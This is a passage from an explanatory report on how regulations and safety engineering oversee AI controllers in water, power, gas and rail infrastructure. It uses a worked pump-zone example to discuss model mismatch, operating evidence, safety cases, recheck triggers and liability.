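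But the alert has little legal force. Recipients had to acknowledge it by 27 May and answer questions about their practices by 18 August, but they face no penalty for ignoring its actions unless doing so also breaks an existing standard. Planners had to say whether their procedures matched the recommendations, not whether a particular model had passed a test. A planner could answer "No", choose "No Plans to Update" and still meet the reporting requirement.

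NERC had reason to expect a poor response to voluntary measures, because it said generator owners were not carrying out its earlier recommendations. It was also working on new mandatory standards under Order No. 901, in which the federal energy regulator told it to fill gaps in the rules for inverter-based plants.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024, is binding law with requirements specific to AI. Apart from its bans, its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. In critical infrastructure, these include AI safety components used in managing and operating road traffic and critical digital infrastructure, and in supplying water, gas, heating and electricity.

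These rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before that date. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the rules for critical infrastructure will apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into products that have their own EU safety laws will apply from 2 August 2028.

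A utility first has to work out whether its controller is a safety component. The amended definition, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, includes a component that "fulfils a safety function" or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. A learned program that shut down the hill zone's pump when suction pressure fell too low would almost certainly qualify.

The optimiser that chooses the setpoint is harder to classify. The utility could argue that it is not a safety component because its purpose is to save electricity. The preamble to the 2024 Act supports this view, describing safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect people or equipment but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. But if the optimiser lets the pressure fall too low, contaminated groundwater could enter the pipes, which looks like a failure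 that endangers health. No court or regulator has had to settle the question, because the rules do not apply yet. A narrow reading would exclude many supervisory controllers, even though an error in one can do as much harm as an error in a safety device.

For high-risk systems, the Act places duties on the provider, which develops the system or puts its name on it, and on the deployer, which uses it. A utility that trains its own controller is both. The 2024 text requires providers to manage risks, test the system, keep automatic logs and design for human oversight. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

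The requirement closest to a check on the model is that training data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. The data must also reflect the setting in which the system will operate. An inspector could reasonably read this as a duty to train on data that represent the real plant. But the Act does not mention as-built records or a field check, and it is unclear how the requirement applies to a policy trained entirely in a simulator. Its training data could be free of errors in the sense that the simulator calculated every pressure correctly, even if a valve was open in the simulated network but closed in the real one.

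Technical standards could settle such questions, but most do not exist yet. A company that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. European Parliament Research reports that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first, on quality management at AI providers, in October 2026. Good quality management can ensure that somebody signs off the hydraulic model, but it does not determine how accurate the model must be.

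The Act may also not cover controllers already in use. As adopted in 2024, it largely exempts high-risk systems that enter service before the rules apply, unless their design later changes significantly. The later start date gives utilities more time to install controllers under that exemption.

### NIST and functional safety

NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework*, published in January 2023, covers every use of AI. It asks organisations to demonstrate that a system is valid and reliable, and to document how far its results hold outside the conditions in which they developed it. For a controller trained on the hill zone's logs, that would mean documenting that the logs contain no flow above 50 litres per second. An organisation can document that limit without knowing that the valve was shut for the whole period the logs cover.

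Functional safety is the engineering discipline of making protective equipment dependable. Its main international standard, IEC 61508, grades safety functions by how often they may fail. At the lowest of its four levels, a device that seldom has to act may fail 1 to 10 per cent of the times it is needed. The standard is binding when a law, regulator or contract requires it.

Learned software fits this approach poorly. Engineers can estimate how often a relay will fail from records of similar relays, and they can check conventional code against a written specification. Neither method establishes what a neural network will do in situations it was not trained on. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at every safety integrity level except the lowest. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, discusses ways to use AI in safety functions, but it is a technical report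 and contains no requirements. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that international AI standards mostly concern office and business computing, and that AI may not meet the safety standards for industrial equipment.

The usual approach is to keep the safety function conventional and let the learned controller handle normal operation. This is sound, but it can leave the learned controller unexamined while it changes the demands on the protective device. Suppose a relief valve fails to open once in every 100 times it is needed, and under the old controls it was needed once in ten years. That averages one failure in 1,000 years. If a learned controller runs the pressure closer to the limit and the valve is needed once a year, the average becomes one failure in 100 years. The valve still meets its specification, but the risk is ten times as high. An engineer who used past operating records to estimate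 how often the valve is needed would miss the change.

### Water, gas and rail

Most water rules that would affect a learned controller regulate results rather than software. The Illinois rule on booster pumps, for example, applies whether a person, a timer or a neural network sets the pump speed. Such rules do not go out of date when the technology changes, but enforcing them depends on someone measuring the pressure in the right place.

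Since 2018, US law has also required water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks and resilience every five years. The assessment covers pipes and automated systems, but utilities do not have to test a hydraulic model against the network. Federal lead rules come closer to requiring utilities to check their records. Utilities had to list the material of every customer's service line by October 2024, but they could enter "unknown", and the list does not include valve positions.

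Gas regulation has a more relevant precedent. After the 2018 explosions in Massachusetts, Congress passed a law in December 2020 that told the federal pipeline regulator to tighten the rules on gas distribution. The rules were to require operators to keep "traceable, reliable, and complete" records of whatever is critical to pressure control, including maps, and to make them available to the people planning construction. The regulator proposed detailed rules in September 2023. Complete records of the sensing lines at Winthrop Avenue would have supplied the missing information, although an engineer would still have had to use them.

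The US Federal Railroad Administration requires railways to keep "legible and correct" plans at signals and junctions. Since 2005 it has also required a railway introducing new computer-based signalling to show, with a high degree of confidence, that risk will not rise. Neither requirement mentions AI, but together they cover both the signalling plans and an AI controller. They apply to signalling on the general railway network, not to self-contained subways such as the Washington Metro.

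The EU AI Act's critical-infrastructure category includes road traffic but not railways. The EU regulates AI in rail equipment through its rail safety and compatibility laws, and the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it adds to those laws.

### New York's inquiry and the Carnegie report

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered an inquiry into utilities' use of AI, not the audit described in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026). Electricity, gas and water utilities had 60 days, until 16 November, to submit their AI policies and a list of every use of AI in their operations. The commission does not appear to have published any findings by early December.

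According to Utility Dive, the commission worries about AI weaknesses including configuration errors and "functional brittleness". It plans to compare the utilities' procedures with commonly accepted AI governance frameworks. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that utilities will have to report twice a year and say whether each system uses classical machine learning or generative AI.

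The list should help, because nobody can supervise controllers without knowing they exist. But the order's definition of AI covers any system whose predictions, recommendations or decisions influence "real or virtual environments", so a chatbot for billing questions and a program that sets pump speeds would both qualify. For old infrastructure, it would be more useful to know which systems can send commands to equipment and where each one's model of the plant came from. The inquiry also excludes New York City's own water system, because the commission regulates private water companies, not municipal ones.

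Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, argue that AI is entering US infrastructure faster than anyone is learning to manage the risks. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and created security problems they are still struggling with. They propose that governments and companies act now, before changes become too difficult or expensive, by applying established methods for introducing new technology into critical systems. They also expect AI to replace staff gradually, leaving fewer people able to step in when something goes wrong.

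The comparison with the internet suits old infrastructure in one respect. A utility can inspect its valves fairly easily before it hands over control, while the staff who know the network still work there. Ten years later, the staff may have left and the savings from automation may already be in the budget. But the report only makes recommendations, which bind nobody unless a government or company adopts them.

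### What the rules leave unchecked

| Instrument | Date | Whom it covers | Legal force | Does it ask for proof that the model matches the plant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance from CISA and ASD’s ACSC | December 2025 | Owners and operators of critical infrastructure | Voluntary | No, though it recommends testing and good data |
| NERC's model-validation standards | From 2014, with revisions | Larger generators' owners and grid planners | Mandatory | Yes, for models used to plan the main grid |
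| Level 3 alert from NERC | May 2025 | Registered generator owners, transmission owners and planners | Replies mandatory, actions voluntary | Yes, for solar, wind and battery plants |
| EU AI Act, critical infrastructure | Applies from December 2027 | Providers and deployers of safety components | Mandatory | Not explicitly; training data must be representative |
| NIST's AI framework | January 2023 | Any organisation | Voluntary | No, but it asks for documented limits |
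| IEC 61508 | 2010 edition | Designers and users of safety equipment | Depends on law or contract | Not for a controller outside the safety function |
| US water risk assessments | 2018 | Systems serving over 3,300 people | Mandatory | No |
| US gas records law | December 2020 | Gas distribution operators, through the regulator | Requires new regulations | It asks for reliable records, not a tested model |
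| US railway signal rules | Computer-based systems since 2005 | Railways on the general network | Mandatory | Plans must be correct; new systems need a safety case |
| New York order | September 2026 | Electricity, gas and private water utilities | Reporting mandatory | No |
| *Load-Bearing* by Pendleton and colleagues | December 2026 | Governments and companies | None | Not a rule |

None of these instruments explicitly requires a water or power utility to compare the model used to train its controller with the plant the controller will run. The utility on the hill could test its optimiser in a simulator, log every command, keep an operator in the loop and list the system in a report to its regulator without inspecting the valve.

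If the optimiser then lowered the setpoint too far, a utility in Illinois could break the booster-pump rule, which applies however AI is defined. But without a sensor in the highest streets, neither the utility nor the regulator would have a reading that showed the violation.

Closing the gap with a single general rule would be hard. Checking a whole network in the field is too expensive for most utilities, and NERC struggled to get even basic settings from the owners of fairly new solar plants. A rule could require checks only on the equipment that a controller's decisions depend on, much as the gas law singles out records critical to pressure control. Someone would still have to identify that equipment for each controller.

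## How should an overseer judge a controller whose model may be wrong?

An overseer, who may be a regulator, an insurer or a utility's own safety engineer, has to decide how much authority a controller should have, usually without knowing whether its model is right. The typical evidence is good simulator results and a period of operation without failures, both of which are weaker evidence than they look.

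### Simulator results and clean records

Suppose a vendor runs the hill zone's controller through 100,000 simulated evenings without a shortage. If the simulator has both mains open, none of those evenings tests the controller with the valve shut, and neither would another 100,000. The tests can still expose software faults and bad responses to events the simulator represents correctly. Mathematical proof has a similar limit. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones.

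Operation on the real plant avoids this problem, but it takes a very long time to rule out rare failures. Suppose the controller has run for 1,000 days without a failure, and each day carries the same independent chance p of one. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5 per cent when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

The 95 per cent upper bound is therefore about 0.3 per cent a day, or roughly one failure a year. As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, this means that if the true rate were any higher, a record this clean would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of occurring. It does not mean there is a 95 per cent chance that the true rate is below the bound.

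Dividing 3 by the number of days without a failure gives roughly the highest daily failure rate consistent with that record, at 95% confidence. To support a claim of less than one failure in ten years, a utility would need about 30 years without a failure, and for less than one in a century it would need about 300.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by a different route. For an observer who starts with no other knowledge, a system that has run for n days without failure has an n/(n + m) chance of running for another m days without failure. After 1,000 such days, the chance is 91 per cent for the next 100 days, 50 per cent for the next 1,000 and about 22 per cent for the next ten years. Anyone who wants more confidence than that needs evidence other than the operating record.

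These calculations also assume that future days will resemble past ones. On the hill, the danger comes on a night when a crew closes the working main. If no crew did so during the 1,000 days, the record contains no test of that situation. The overseer should count those nights instead of days, and even ten of them without a failure would still leave an upper bound of 26 per cent a night.

The log must also be able to show failures. If the top streets have no sensor, "no failures" may only mean that nobody measured any. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) found that when logs count errors without recording their type, even a deliberately cautious reading can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions. For a fallback switch, such a log would not distinguish a needless takeover from a missed danger.

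A clean record also loses much of its value when something changes. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer roads. Even with 90 per cent confidence that summer was no more dangerous, 1,000 clean winter trials were worth only about 120 summer ones. The car's software stayed the same in that example. Changing the software as well makes the record weaker still, because test results support a reliability claim only for the version tested, according to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021). On a strict reading of that rule, a controller retrained every month never has more than about 30 days of evidence, which gives an upper bound of nearly 10 per cent a day on its chance of failure.

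Zhao and colleagues suggest that if conventional safety devices catch most of the learned part's failures, the whole system's failure rate may stay roughly constant even as the learned part changes. But they add that retraining also changes which failures those devices have to catch.

The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) state in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component, and that testing alone cannot give significant assurance for most AI systems.

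### What better evidence looks like

A utility might be able to show that the hill zone's controller is safe for setpoints of 55 to 60 metres and flows up to 60 litres per second with both mains open, but nobody can show that it is safe in general. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is mainly about robots, recommends stating the conditions under which a claim holds, the assumptions behind it, and the changes that should lead to restrictions or new tests.

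Next, an engineer can find out which records the claim depends on by changing them one at a time in the hydraulic model and recalculating the result. The table shows the results for the evening peak at the lowest permitted setpoint, 55 metres. The top streets need 20 metres of head at that time.

| What is different from the records | Head in the top streets (metres) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 27 |
| The pump is worn | 26 |
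| Both mains have 50% more resistance | 25.5 |
| The outlet sensor reads 5 metres too high | 22 |
| One main is shut | 18 |

Only the shut main takes the streets below the limit, so the engineer should have the valves on the two mains checked first. That takes one crew a few hours, while a survey of the whole network could take years. The engineer should also try errors in combination, and repeat the exercise when the controller changes, because the pendulum experiment showed that a parameter's importance depends on the controller. The method can't test a cross-connection that is missing from the map.

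Grid regulators now distinguish between checking a model against documents and checking it against measurements. FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026) defines "model verification" as reviewing design and settings documents to confirm that the model represents the equipment, and "model validation" as comparing simulated results with measured ones. On the hill, the model would pass verification because the documents show the valve open. It would fail validation only if the utility measured in the right place and included the evening peak, when the shortfall is 9 metres. At a typical night flow of 10 litres per second, the shortfall shrinks to 25 centimetres, which an ordinary sensor could miss.

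In shadow mode, the utility cannot measure the effect of the controller's recommendations because it does not apply them. If the controller recommends 48 metres while the real setpoint stays at 60, the utility has to calculate what 48 would have done, and a calculation that assumes both mains are open gives an acceptable 20 metres. Salako and Muhammad describe the same difficulty in self-driving cars. A safe outcome after braking does not show that braking was necessary, and any estimate of what would have happened without braking depends on a model.

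The overseer should log the controller's predictions as well as its commands. During the trial, the controller's model should predict the pressure in the top streets at the setpoint actually in use. At the evening peak, it would predict 32 metres, while a temporary sensor would read 23.

After shadow mode, the utility can widen the controller's authority in stages. Aircraft certification is similar, according to *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014). Flight tests might cover about 1,000 flights, although a successful type will make tens of millions. Before certification, the authorities need confidence only in roughly the first six months, when few aircraft are in service. Safe operation over that period then supports the next one, with a larger fleet. On the hill, the utility could lower the minimum setpoint by a metre each month, as long as the measured pressures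 matched the predictions. Staging works less well for rare events, because a hundred small reductions on ordinary evenings would not test what happens on a night with one main closed.

### When should the utility check again?

Repairs often make records wrong, so a natural time to check them is right after a repair. The utility could program its maintenance system to return the controller to its narrowest limits when a work order on certain equipment is closed, and to keep it there until someone completes the check.

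| Event | What may have changed | Check before restoring full authority |
|---|---|---|
| Crew repairs a main | A valve may still be shut | Confirm valve positions and compare pressures at the next evening peak |
| Crew overhauls or replaces the pump | Maximum pressure and gain | Measure pressure at two speeds and two flows |
| Technician moves or replaces a sensor | The reading may come from the wrong pipe | Change the pump speed slightly and see whether the reading responds |
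| Vendor retrains the controller | Its response to unusual readings | Repeat the failed-sensor tests, then return to shadow mode |
| Large new customer connects | Flows may exceed the stated range | Recalculate the range and measure at the new peak |

Before a crew in Massachusetts abandoned an old gas main in 2018, a check like this could have shown that the pressure regulators' sensing lines were still attached to it.

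Triggers only work for changes that somebody reports, so the utility also needs a check at fixed intervals. Automatic monitoring can catch some of the unreported changes. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) reviews systems in which monitoring prompts a new safety evaluation when conditions change, and describes an automotive safety case that includes a monitor for inputs unlike the training data. On the hill, though, the flow and outlet pressure look the same with the valve open or shut, so a monitor that used only those readings would not raise an alarm.

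### A safety case for the hill zone

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers often draw it as a diagram that breaks the main claim into smaller ones and links each to its evidence. A safety case is useful to an overseer because it shows what the conclusion depends on. Here is a short one for the pressure zone.

The claim is that the top streets will have at least 20 metres of head at flows up to 60 litres per second while the learned controller chooses the setpoint.

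| Premise | Evidence | If one main is really shut |
|---|---|---|
| The pump house never accepts a setpoint below 55 metres | Test of a fixed limit in the local controller | Still true |
| The pump can hold that setpoint at 60 litres per second | Full-speed test with a separate pressure gauge | Still true |
| The top streets are 25 metres above the pump | Land survey | Still true |
| The two mains lose no more than 3 metres of head | Hydraulic model built from the valve map | False, because the open main loses 12 metres |

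The argument is that 55 − 25 − 3 = 27, which leaves 7 metres to spare. The logic is valid and three premises are well supported, but the fourth depends on the plant records. If that premise is false, the top streets get 18 metres and the conclusion is false too.

According to *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, treats an argument as valid only if every claim has evidence and that evidence rests on factual, objective data. The hydraulic model is evidence, but an unchecked valve map is a poor basis for it.

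The utility can fix the argument by sending a crew to inspect the valves and measure the head loss at the evening peak. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), field data should be recent, authentic and traceable to the version of the system in use. An inspection report that records the date would meet that standard until the next repair.

Alternatively, the utility can assume that one main is always shut and raise the minimum setpoint to 57 metres. The top streets then get 57 − 25 − 12 = 20 metres whether or not the map is right. This gives up 2 metres of the possible saving, but may cost less than repeated inspections. The higher setpoint does not protect the top streets if a crew closes the only open main, so the case must also require a crew to confirm that the other main is carrying water before anyone closes either one.

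A safety case can become a formality if the people writing it look only for evidence that supports it. One way to prevent this is to list "defeaters", which are specific reasons why a premise might be false. For the fourth premise, these would include a shut valve, a blocked pipe and an unmapped connection. An overseer who finds no defeaters listed under a premise based on old records should ask for them.

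*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* argues that a safety case should remain open after launch so that operating evidence can strengthen or overturn its claims. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes workshops in which nuclear regulators, plant operators and technologists examined a mock safety case for an AI system that looks for anomalies in live plant data. The participants suggested independent checks of the data and tight boundaries to keep the AI within the conditions it was trained on. They also concluded that being able to explain the AI's output is not enough for uses with serious safety consequences.

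### Repair the records, deploy within limits, or keep AI advisory?

People who accept all of this evidence can still disagree about what a utility with poor records should do now.

One answer is to repair the records first. The same records may supply the simulator, the safety filter and the alarm levels, so correcting them can improve all three. It also helps repair crews, even if the utility never uses AI. Grid regulation comes closest to an official version of this position, although the two sources cited here are not about learned controllers. FERC, the US federal energy regulator, approved new standards so that planners and operators would have the data and models they need. Williams's *Upcoming Changes to MOD-026 and MOD-027*, an article for the Texas grid's reliability organisation, calls models that do not match real behaviour an ongoing risk.

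The main objection is that repairing records never ends. A crew can make a record wrong the night after a survey, and few utilities can afford to survey everything. The proposal is much easier to defend if supporters limit it to the records that a utility's safety case depends on, which on the hill are the records for two valves.

Another answer is to deploy the controller within tight limits and learn how the plant behaves by running it. No practical amount of advance testing can establish a very low failure rate, so deployment always has to begin before the evidence is complete. Bishop and colleagues make this argument about self-driving cars. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) reports that they consider it inevitable that developers will build up confidence during deployment, and that they offer a method for limiting the risk in the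 meantime. The nuclear regulators support part of this approach, noting that if conventional systems allow only safe outputs through, an overseer can trust those systems instead of the AI.

The objection is that an overseer can learn from operation only what happens and is measured. The limits may also be based on the wrong map, as the safety filter's were. And a controller that stays within its limits can still make protective devices act more often, as in the relief-valve example. The nuclear regulators describe a similar case, in which an AI system recommends less maintenance on a reactor's turbine and the resulting shutdowns put extra demands on the reactor's protection.

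The cautious answer is to keep learned systems advisory. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) comes closest to this. It advises limiting AI's active control without a human in the loop and states that "ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety". Operators may know things that are missing from the map, and staying involved preserves the skills they will need when the software fails.

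But advice that operators routinely accept works much like control, and some decisions, like those in the Spanish blackout, come too fast for a person to make.

The choice should depend on how much harm a wrong command could do and whether anyone could detect and reverse it in time. The nuclear regulators sort AI systems similarly, by the significance of a failure and how much autonomy the system has. For the hill zone, where pressure problems are measurable and a higher setpoint would usually correct them within minutes, the best choice is to check the two valves, install a sensor in the top streets and then deploy within limits. Without that sensor, none of the three positions offers much protection. The utility might never learn that a repaired record had become wrong again, the limits would have no feedback, and the operator would have no reason to reject bad advice.

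### The cost of waiting

Delaying an AI controller also carries risk, because existing control fails on worn equipment too, as the accidents with conventional automation showed, and operators make mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini use the example of robotic surgery to make the general point that a machine that is only moderately dependable may still reduce the risk in tasks where people often fail.

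Suppose the hill zone's present controls leave the top streets short of water on 6 evenings a year. A learned controller would cut that to 2 if its model is right but raise it to 12 if a main is shut, and engineers put the chance of a shut main at 20 per cent. The table compares three plans over three years. It assumes that a check would find the closed valve and that the utility would then open it.

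| Plan | Expected evenings with a shortage |
|---|---|
| Deploy at once, without checking | 12 |
| Survey the whole network for three years first | 18 |
| Spend one month checking the important valves, then deploy | About 6 |

With these invented figures, deploying the controller unchecked is better than waiting for perfect records, and a short check is much better than either. The result would change if the learned controller's failures were more serious. A few evenings of weak showers are a nuisance, but if low pressure draws contaminated water into the pipes, one evening could do more harm than all the others combined. An overseer should compare the severity of failures under the old and new controls as well as their number.

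### Who should answer for a mismatch?

Several organisations may have contributed to a bad command, and each can plausibly blame another. CISA advises owners to agree on responsibilities in advance with the AI manufacturer, the equipment supplier and any integrator (the company that connects the parts). It also recommends that vendors tell customers when they find signs that an AI system can give improper advice or act inappropriately.

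A sensible rule is to hold each organisation responsible for what it is best placed to check. The owner can send a crew to a valve, so it should answer for the condition of the plant and the accuracy of the records it supplies. The vendor knows how it trained the controller, so it should state the controller's assumptions, such as that two mains are open, and what happens when an assumption is false. The integrator should prove that the value labelled "pump outlet" comes from the pump outlet. The regulator should ask for the evidence and make sure that somebody measures the result.

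Grid rules already divide some of this work between two organisations. Williams explains that generator owners must submit evidence for their models to transmission planners, who have 90 days to reply on whether the models are usable. The reply is useful because it puts a second organisation's judgement on record. Williams is describing two older standards, which a new one replaced on 1 April 2026, according to GE Vernova.

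A contract could do the same for a learned controller. The vendor would list the records that its safety case depends on, and the owner would confirm each one and report later changes. But a vendor could protect itself by listing every pipe and valve in the network, which no owner could confirm. The vendor should therefore state what would go wrong if each entry were false, and the overseer should question any entry whose being false would have no serious consequence.

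None of these agreements should reduce the owner's duty to the public, since customers in the top streets have no contract with the vendor. Regulators also have to be careful about taking on the owner's role. Participants in the nuclear workshops thought live access to plant data could help regulators, but worried that it might shift legal responsibility towards the regulators.

### What can small utilities afford?

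For a small utility, the first question is whether the controller would save enough to pay for its own supervision. Suppose the hill zone's average flow is 40 litres per second, and the controller lowers the average setpoint by 5 metres. With a pump and motor that are together 70 per cent efficient, the power saved is

9.81 × 0.04 × 5 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 2.8 kW

That is about 24,500 kilowatt-hours a year, worth roughly $3,000 at 12 cents each. For one small zone, that sum is unlikely to cover the vendor's fee, a sensor in the top streets, valve inspections after repairs and an engineer's time to review the results.

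CISA's advice to consider established technology first, and to ask whether the organisation has the capacity to maintain an AI system, matters most here. On the hill, a timer that lowers the setpoint at night might deliver much of the saving. Like the AI controller, it would need a pressure sensor and a valve check, but it would not need retraining, shadow mode or a specialist assessor.

Small utilities that want learned control could share some of the cost. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) notes that reusing the structure of an argument makes a new safety case easier to build. Twenty towns with similar pump stations could use one template and employ one engineer to review the results, though each town would still have to send someone to check its own valves.
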